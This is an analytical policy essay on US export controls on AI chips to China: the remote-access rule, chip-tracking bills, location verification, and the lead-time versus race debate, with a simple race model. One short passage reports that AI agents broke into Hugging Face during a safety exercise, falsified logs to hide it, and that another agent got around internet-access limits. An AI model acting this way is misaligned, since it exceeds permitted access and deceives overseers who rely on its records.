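BIS's reasons for the rule overlap with some concerns of AI safety advocates. It warns that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, and also mentions cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. It does not mention loss of human control, and the dangers it describes come from foreign militaries and intelligence services. The stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models.

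The rule does nothing to slow AI development in general. It sets no limit on American developers, and after Chinese customers leave, the owners of the rented chips will look for other customers, who may well be American or European AI companies.

The rule could widen the American lead considerably. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute would fall from about 14 percent to 9 percent if they lost everything they rent abroad. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because BIS may grant some licenses, and companies can keep rentals below the threshold or move them to the United States.

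The rule also helps safety advocates who want to know who uses large amounts of compute. Data centers that buy advanced American chips will have to look into who owns their customers, and suppliers must be able to show BIS the results. The monthly reports will add information about American-owned data centers in the five countries.

The records have large gaps, though. Most will stay with suppliers and data centers unless BIS asks for them. They will show who owns a customer, but not necessarily what it is training or whether anyone has tested the model. The British developer in the table could train a dangerous model on 100,000 chips without BIS hearing about it.

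BIS could learn more by attaching conditions to licenses. Because it decides applications case by case, it could require a data center to report large training runs by its Chinese customers, or require those customers to test their models for dangerous abilities. The rule does not require BIS to impose either condition.

### Enforcement and public comments

The presumption of knowledge should make violations easier to prove. A supplier can no longer protect itself by not asking questions, and BIS doesn't need to find an email showing that someone knew about a Chinese customer. BIS has about a dozen agents overseas, so it makes sense to have chip companies collect the evidence. But Nvidia had difficulty inspecting Megaspeed's shipments, and will now depend on operators like Megaspeed to tell it about their customers.

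A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators, getting 14,000 chips without crossing the threshold with any of them. Chips spread across unlinked sites would be nearly useless for training a large model but would work well for running finished models, since each site can serve its own users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than use.

The recommender exemption will also be difficult to police, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and help train a language model at night. An inspector couldn't detect this by counting chips, so BIS would need usage records from the data center or some way to check what the chips are doing.

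BIS relied on ECRA to issue the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime. No submissions appear to have attracted public attention by early December. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites to be important issues for the industry, which will probably ask for looser versions of both.

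Safety organizations can comment too, whereas they have no formal role in licensing decisions. They could ask BIS to make reports on large training runs a standard license condition, which it could do without covering more chips or countries. Closing the gap for data centers in the United States would be harder, because BIS would need a legal basis for controlling chips that nobody has exported. The Remote Access Security Act, or a similar law covering remote access itself, might provide one.

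## The Chip Security Act and the groups that campaigned for chip controls

The Chip Security Act would make BIS require a way to check where exported chips are, whereas the rule on remote access makes suppliers find out who uses their chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to passing it as part of the annual defense bill. The bill's sponsors mainly want to stop chip smuggling to China, but some AI safety researchers want location checks because they could also help verify an international limit on AI training.

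On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding the bill and two related measures to the defense package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. This was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and President Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defense package every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), thought Trump would sign because he wanted the military spending.

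### What the bill would require

The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the version Cotton introduced, with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered in June. Eastland's sources said the three bills changed little in the final negotiations.

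| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Audits, sworn inventories, location signals or another method Commerce accepts |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them from license holders | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
| Study of ways to verify what chips are computing | Required | Not mentioned |
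| Study of ways to alter smuggled chips | Required | Not mentioned |
| Stronger measures later | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Waiver | None | Allowed, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The June version covers AI data center chips sent to any foreign country. A shipment to Norway or Japan would need some kind of check even if it didn't need a license. Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company. An American company that keeps continuous control of its chips abroad could simply attest that they are all accounted for. Microsoft could probably do this for its own data centers, while a small Malaysian operator might need inspections or location signals.

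Commerce could also keep a register of the location and current user of every exported chip, though it would not have to, and could require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. The register would be the most useful part of the bill for safety advocates who want to know who holds large amounts of compute.

If Trump signed the bill on December 31, BIS would have until July 29, 2027 to report to Congress on the methods it planned to use, until September 27 to propose a rule, and until the end of the year to finish it. The June text provides no extra money for this work and no penalty for missing a deadline. BIS may miss these deadlines, since it left the Diffusion Rule in the regulations for 18 months after announcing its end.

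BIS would also need people to follow up on failed checks. Estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI put the chips outside both the United States and China at the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s. If they were all H100s and one in a thousand failed a check on a given day, there would be 3,600 failures, many of them from chips switched off for repairs. The bill gives companies time to fix or explain a failure before they have to report it, which would considerably reduce the number BIS had to follow up. Even so, BIS recently lost track of dozens of its own overdue inspections, and it would need a much better system to handle automatic alerts.

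### How a chip can show where it is

Location signals work by timing an exchange of messages between a chip and a server at a known location. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and returns. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is random, the chip couldn't have prepared its answer in advance.

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the time between question and answer limits how far away the chip can be:

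maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the maximum distance is 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2, or 1,000 kilometers. Indirect cables and busy equipment slow the reply down, so the chip may be much closer. If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply means the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a version of the location check that uses several servers around the world. The reply time to each server gives a circle that must contain the chip, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. The method is least useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out. A slower reply would be inconclusive and wouldn't show that anyone had moved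 the chip.

The test also can't show what a chip is computing or who is using it. A chip in Malaysia sends the same reply whether a local bank uses it to detect fraud or a Chinese laboratory rents it to train a model. BIS would still need customer records to tell the difference, which is why the new rule on remote access calls for them.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't stop anyone from using it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the bill would not let officials disable a chip they found in China. A failed location check would mainly help them decide which buyer to investigate and whether to approve that buyer's next order. In the Megaspeed case, it could have given investigators evidence much earlier than a visit to the company's offices did.

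### A limit on training

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, treats chip tracking as a matter of international security in a paper he wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper compares AI chips to weapons of mass destruction and discusses location checks as a form of nonproliferation, according to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to keep count of chips much as they try to keep count of the dangerous materials they restrict.

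If the United States, China and other countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would first need to know which sites could break the limit. A site with 50,000 H100s could do so in about two months, so inspectors with a register would know to watch it closely. Regular location checks would give them some confidence that its owner hadn't moved half the chips to an undeclared building.

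The checks could not show whether the chips had spent those two months training a model or answering customers' questions. To learn that, inspectors would need workload verification, a way to confirm what kind of computation a chip has performed. Cotton's original bill would have required Commerce to study this. The June text leaves it out, although Commerce could still include it in a review under a general clause about preventing unauthorized use.

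Two other gaps would matter more in an agreement with China. The bill does not direct Commerce to apply checks to chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, and Beijing would hardly accept an agreement that subjected only China to inspections. The bill also would not put checks on Huawei's chips. It could therefore help develop the technology and give BIS experience with it, but extending the checks to the countries that matter most would take another law and a good deal of diplomacy.

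### Objections from Nvidia and China

Nvidia has avoided saying publicly whether it could meet the bill's requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

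Nvidia's own products are evidence for Foster's position. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips, and confirmed that the software could show which country the chips were in. In September 2026, CSET concluded that location signals would be the cheapest of the main options in the bill, Infobae reported. Software can check thousands of chips at once, without inspectors having to travel to every site.

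Nvidia also argued that there was little smuggling to prevent. In October 2026 it called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already had. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute inside China, though that estimate includes undetected smuggling.

Nvidia changed course on November 30, three days before Jensen Huang's public testimony. It said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence and would make the results available for Commerce audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data center chips, probably a small share of the world total. The announcement badly weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible, but it is not a substitute for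 a law, because Nvidia chooses which customers to include and could drop the requirement once Congress loses interest.

China objected for a different reason. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its chief security officer later wrote that kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would be a gift to hackers.

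A location signal doesn't need to give anyone control over a chip, and the June 2026 text states that the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any change to hardware. But Beijing had some reason to be suspicious in 2025, because Cotton's bill had asked Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could well include disabling them. Removing that study made the bill easier to defend abroad but also dropped the part that might have made smuggled chips useless.

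### The GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH Acts

The campaign for chip controls also produced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, an exporter would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving foreign customers better terms. It would also have had to promise that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home markets.

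The Senate included the measure in its defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators removed it from the final version. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with support from the White House. Republican senator Jim Banks, its main sponsor, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. The January 2026 rule on H200s includes part of the idea, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders.

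Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren then sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the two measures now attached to the defense package with the Chip Security Act. (The other is the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China.) The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it in April, would change how BIS licenses chips for China in several ways:

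- It would cancel existing licenses and block new ones until officials had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.
- After that, BIS would have to give two congressional committees each application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving it.
- Officials would have to certify that a sale would not reduce the American lead in total computing power or help China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations.

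According to Eastland, the December version would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, which might settle some of the doubts about whether BIS had the authority to issue its November rule.

The bill responds to the H20 and H200 decisions, in which the administration loosened controls without needing Congress's approval. Under the bill, lawmakers would at least know about a sale in advance. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes an earlier House version that would also have let them block a license by joint resolution. But a President can veto a joint resolution, so a determined President could probably still trade chips for something else in negotiations with Beijing.

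### Who campaigned for the bills, and why

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favors AI safeguards, supported the GAIN AI Act on competitive grounds. ARI's statement in MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* called advanced chips "the jet engine" that would let the American AI industry lead. This argument is unusual for a group worried about AI risks, unless the group thinks an American lead is safer than a close contest.

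ARI also pushed for enforcement. Its president, Brad Carson, was one of 15 security and AI policy figures who asked the Justice Department in November 2026 to investigate what Nvidia knew about smuggling, according to HeadTopics' *Congress moves to scrutinize Nvidia, AI safety after midterms shift Washington mood*. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said he felt "empowered and emboldened" by the new mood in Washington. In early December he said at least a couple of the chip measures had up to a 65 percent chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips.

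Anthropic has been a prominent supporter of chip controls among AI developers. In April 2025 it asked the government to keep the Diffusion Rule with some changes and to spend more on export enforcement, arguing that both would protect America's advantage in compute. Nvidia responded that American companies should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about smugglers. Anthropic does a great deal of safety research, but it also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

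Some of these groups share a funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave CSET $55 million when the center opened in 2019 and has funded much of the AI safety field. This helps explain why opponents see the groups as a single campaign, though the grant doesn't make CSET's estimates of tracking costs wrong.

National security groups and politicians made the case against China more bluntly. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the Chip Security Act as a way to keep advanced technology from China and other adversaries. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, its chairman, Brian Mast, said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Senator Jim Banks promoted the OVERWATCH Act as a way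 to ensure "continued American AI dominance" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

The public argument was mostly about competition, even when AI safety groups made it. This was probably good tactics. A House committee approved the OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2, with support from both parties, and it is hard to imagine a similar vote for a bill about loss of human control. But lawmakers who supported the bill for competitive reasons have not committed to limiting American developers later, and some will see such limits as a competitive disadvantage.

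### The backlash

Opponents accused the campaign of having hidden motives. In January 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared a post claiming that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating the OVERWATCH Act to tie the President's hands. Mast, the Republican sponsor of the House version, replied that he was building on Trump's own restrictions. He said Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s, but that his own advice was not to. Fifteen other Republicans had cosponsored the bill.

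Nvidia came closer to accusing its opponents of wanting to hold AI back. In 2025 it compared the GAIN AI Act to the Diffusion Rule, which it said was based on "doomer science fiction". "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. According to Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington's China Hawks*, Huang also called the label "China hawk" a "badge of shame".

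The people making these attacks seem to have either inconsistent views or a financial interest in chip sales. Woodhouse points out in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* that Sacks warns regulation could make America lose the AI race, yet supports selling all but the newest chips to its main competitor. Huang is more consistent, since he has said it may not matter which country gets there first, but Nvidia earns money from both countries.

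The GAIN AI Act would have sent more chips to American developers, and the Chip Security Act would not affect chips in the United States, which doesn't fit the claim that the bills are a cover for slowing AI. People who wanted to slow AI everywhere would have little reason to make either bill their main tool. But national security does help politicians with different aims work together. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told the Hindustan Times that it "gives all sides cover to deal".

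Critics have better grounds to worry about what might follow. Hendrycks and his coauthors openly want to control the spread of AI chips, and a tracking system that BIS builds to catch smugglers could later help enforce limits on training. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting, so the license issuer could decide who used the chip as well as learn where it was.

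## Whether denying chips to China slows dangerous AI development or feeds a race

Some supporters of chip controls who worry about AI safety argue that an American lead gives developers time to make their models safe. Critics argue that denying chips to China creates a race in which neither side can risk being careful. Evidence up to December 2026 partly supports both views. The controls probably delayed Chinese developers by a few months, but American developers have paused for safety for only weeks at a time, and the US government has twice relaxed controls as part of trade deals.

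"Slowing AI" can mean that Chinese developers fall further behind, or that the whole world reaches dangerous capabilities later. Neither is the same as making development safer. If a control sends 100,000 chips to Texas instead of Shanghai, Chinese development slows and American development may speed up, but nobody's model becomes safer unless the chips' owner in Texas decides to spend time on safety.

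### The lead-time argument

The case for denying chips to China as a safety measure is that it widens the American lead, that a wider lead gives American developers time to work on safety before a Chinese rival can overtake them, and that they then use the time for that purpose.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known proponent, though he made the argument in parts. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) mainly defended the need for a US lead. Amodei expected AI that could outdo almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips, so export controls could decide whether China built it at the same time as the United States. His concern was largely military. He thought a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI systems would help build better ones.

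In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He calls this pacing and says it does not mean halting training. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China. He therefore wanted to keep that lead as large as possible, partly through tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

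*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also calls for the United States to compete with China and keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors. But it describes a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. If this is right, pursuing a decisive lead would be dangerous, even for a country that planned to use it for safety.

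### How many months the chips buy

By public release dates, Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds another two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months. It also reports IFP's estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about half of that by distilling American models.

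These figures allow a rough estimate of what a chip rule can achieve. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the lead grows by the same amount with each doubling:

extra lead from halving Chinese compute ≈ 13 months ÷ 4 ≈ 3 months

Rented foreign chips make up a little over a third of China's compute, by ChinaTalk's earlier count. If the November 2026 rule on remote access removed all of them, the American lead would grow by about two months, or one month if Chinese labs still made up half of that through distillation. The leading Chinese labs may depend on rented chips more than other companies do, which would make the effect larger.

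Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives compute somewhat more weight, estimating that a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. But it also argues that China's strategy is to accept a lag in models and get ahead in applying them, for example in factories and weapons. A lead in models might then have little effect on the military balance that worried Amodei in 2025.

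Stopping distillation entirely would add more than six months to the US lead, several times the likely effect of the remote-access rule. BIS can do little about distillation, because a company doesn't need a shipment of chips to copy a model's answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, AI companies could widen the lead more by protecting their models than BIS could with another chip rule.

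### Whether the lead is long enough to use

Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. If every month of American delay shortens the American lead by a month, a lead of seven to nine months is too short for a delay of that length.

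Slowing American AI development may shrink the lead over China by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American labs hold back each new model for six more months of testing. Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen. Limiting the compute that American labs use would reduce their lead, but by the arithmetic above, giving up half of it would set them back only about three months.

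If American developers already have a large enough lead to spend extra months on testing, they don't need a wider one before they start. That would be good news for safety advocates, but it would weaken their case for denying chips to China.

There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes putting that question to people in Washington who wanted tighter export controls so that the United States could safely slow down. None of them had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, because people who fear losing treat any Chinese strength as a sign that China is catching up. They cite, for example, China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States, although Chinese AI companies are short of chips rather than power. If she is right, widening the lead by two months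 would not make anyone in Washington more willing to slow down.

### What developers did in 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during security tests, said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

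These pauses are evidence that developers will stop for a while when something goes badly wrong. They are weaker evidence for the lead-time argument, because accidents prompted them and a pause of a few weeks would fit inside a two-month lead as well as a seven-month one.

Amodei's call for pacing comes closer to supporting the argument. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. He said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that this work had begun. He also proposed a law with testing and auditing requirements and speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. But he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

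Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, even if it sets a good example on safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic draws others into a race toward superintelligence while its own safety standards remain far too low. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

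American developers also compete with each other. A company that delays a model for six months may lose customers to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up, and export controls can't prevent that. Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on limits, but says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one obstacle. Government support for coordination matters more to the lead-time argument than another restriction on China would.

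### Delaying the spread of dangerous models

Denying China chips can improve safety even without American restraint. Most Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once it's released. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects a Chinese model to match it within months. If chip controls delay the Chinese model, they give hospitals, banks and software companies more time to fix weaknesses that it could help criminals exploit.

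This is the most convincing safety benefit of the controls, but it is limited. A few more months would help people repair software, but would help less with dangers that have no quick remedy, such as biological weapons. The controls also don't prevent an American lab from losing control of its own model, or an American company from publishing an equally dangerous one.

### The argument that denial feeds a race

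Critics were warning about the race narrative before the chip controls existed. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners and makes cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China was racing toward superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten also argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence.

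In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object on strategic grounds that a government that expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power should assume its rivals expect the same and may attack rather than lose. They think both sides would do better to hold back, provided each could trust the other to do the same. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related criticism of Amodei, asking how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage he wants.

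The case against denying chips to China is that it may give American officials a reason to refuse limits on AI development at home, push China toward self-sufficiency in chips, and weaken the trust needed for an agreement.

Officials have used the race as a reason not to slow down. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts." In September 2026, Trump dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow AI, saying he wanted to keep America's lead and that "whoever wins AI wins," as Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*.

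But it's doubtful that chip controls caused this. Sacks supported selling H200s to China while arguing against regulation at home, and Trump approved the sales. President Biden tightened the chip controls in October 2023, the same month he ordered American developers to report large training runs. A government can therefore deny chips and regulate its own companies, or do neither.

The argument about self-sufficiency is stronger. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, and they did bring Huawei more customers. The controls still slow China more than they help it, but that could change if Chinese memory production grows quickly.

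The reaction in China to Amodei's essay supports the critics' point about trust. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back and keep it out of global AI governance. The newspaper might have attacked an American proposal to slow AI regardless of what the proposal said about chips. But Amodei made the accusation easy by asking China to cooperate on safety while calling for tighter controls against it.

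### A model of a race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about races into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

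The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe success at 1, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and complete safety would take a year of extra work. One team has a six-month lead, which is a capability advantage of 0.5, and might want to spend nine months on safety (s = 0.75). The follower could then win by spending slightly less than three months on safety, with about a 25 percent chance that its AI would be safe. If enmity is 1, the follower prefers that gamble to certain defeat. So the leader has to cut its safety work to six months, at which point the follower could catch up only by taking no precautions.

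More generally, the follower gets s minus the lead if it overtakes, and (1 − e) × s if it lets the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

leader's safety ≤ lead ÷ enmity

The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to this limit, or 1 if the limit is higher. The chance of disaster comes out as follows:

| Lead | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 67% | 75% |
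| 6 months | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 9 months | 0% | 0% | 25% |

These are the safest stable outcomes. In other stable outcomes, the two teams keep each other at lower safety levels. In the worst of these, the leader's safety level is no higher than its lead, regardless of how much enmity there is between the teams.

In the table, doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity. A chip control therefore makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. If a rule lengthened the lead from six months to seven but raised enmity from 0.75 to 1, the risk would rise from 33 to 42 percent. The lead-time argument and the race critique can both be correct in this model. Nobody has measured how chip controls affect enmity.

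Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about everyone's capabilities. Information adds danger because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety it must give up to win. The finding about information is awkward for safety advocates who want governments to track compute, although the same information could help verify an agreement, a possibility the model doesn't include.

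### What the model leaves out

Several American and several Chinese companies release AI models every few months, and any of them could cause serious harm, whereas the race model has a single finish line and a single winner. If OpenAI's closest rival is Anthropic, its lead over Anthropic limits how much safety work it can do, and chip controls on China do not affect that lead.

The teams also can't copy each other, so the model leaves out an effect that makes an American slowdown less of a disadvantage than it looks. Precautions only slow a team down, even though a company may attract customers by being safer. Finally, the model fixes enmity and capability before the race begins, but restricting a rival's chips may change both.

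In a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, losing control can be worse than losing the race. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the model has four outcomes, depending on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up.

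Amodei assumes in his essay that China would sprint, and proposes chip controls to stop it from catching up. In the newer model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid. This suggests that evidence about dangerous incidents could do more than another export control to make Chinese leaders accept limits. It's only a model, but sharing such evidence would take little effort, and the two governments have begun to discuss it.

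### The Affiliates Rule

How the US government uses export controls in trade talks is evidence of what it wants from the controls. On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS adds those parties' stakes together, so the rule would cover a data center operator if one listed company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 20 percent. Without the rule, a listed AI developer can set up a subsidiary under a new name and often keep buying through it until officials list it too.

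Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year. The two governments had reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, in which the United States set the rule aside and China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). In September 2026 they extended the truce to January 10, 2027. On November 9, a day before the rule would have taken effect again, BIS extended the suspension to the same date.

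Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS had received public comments on the rule but did not consider them when it made this decision. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) found no substantive public reason for the extension beyond the need to continue the existing suspension. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* says the rule's return may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

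The suspension weakens the lead-time argument, because a lead that depends on export controls lasts only as long as the government wants to keep them. It is also partial evidence against the race critique, because two governments determined to beat each other above all else would not so readily have traded a chip loophole for minerals. Both were willing to give up some advantage in AI or the materials behind it for economic peace, though neither asked for anything that would make AI safer.

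### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions as candid and constructive. After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and said it respected the American wording.

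In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. These topics are closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates than any reason BIS has given for its chip controls. Public accounts do not make clear whether the round planned for November took place.

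Bessent announced these plans days before BIS released its rule on remote access. Chinese officials had agreed to the dialogue after four years of chip controls, so denying chips doesn't rule out talks about safety, though it may limit what they can achieve. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. He also said China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder.

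Even an incident channel would first require domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, and the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 is dormant. An agreement with China may therefore depend on the US government regulating American companies, which it has so far refused to do for fear of losing to China.

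### Chips as leverage for an agreement

The controls could in principle help the United States reach an agreement with China. China's AI companies want better chips, and the United States could offer those chips in return for limits on training and inspections to check compliance. Amodei proposes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. An offer of chips could make the more demanding levels attractive to Beijing.

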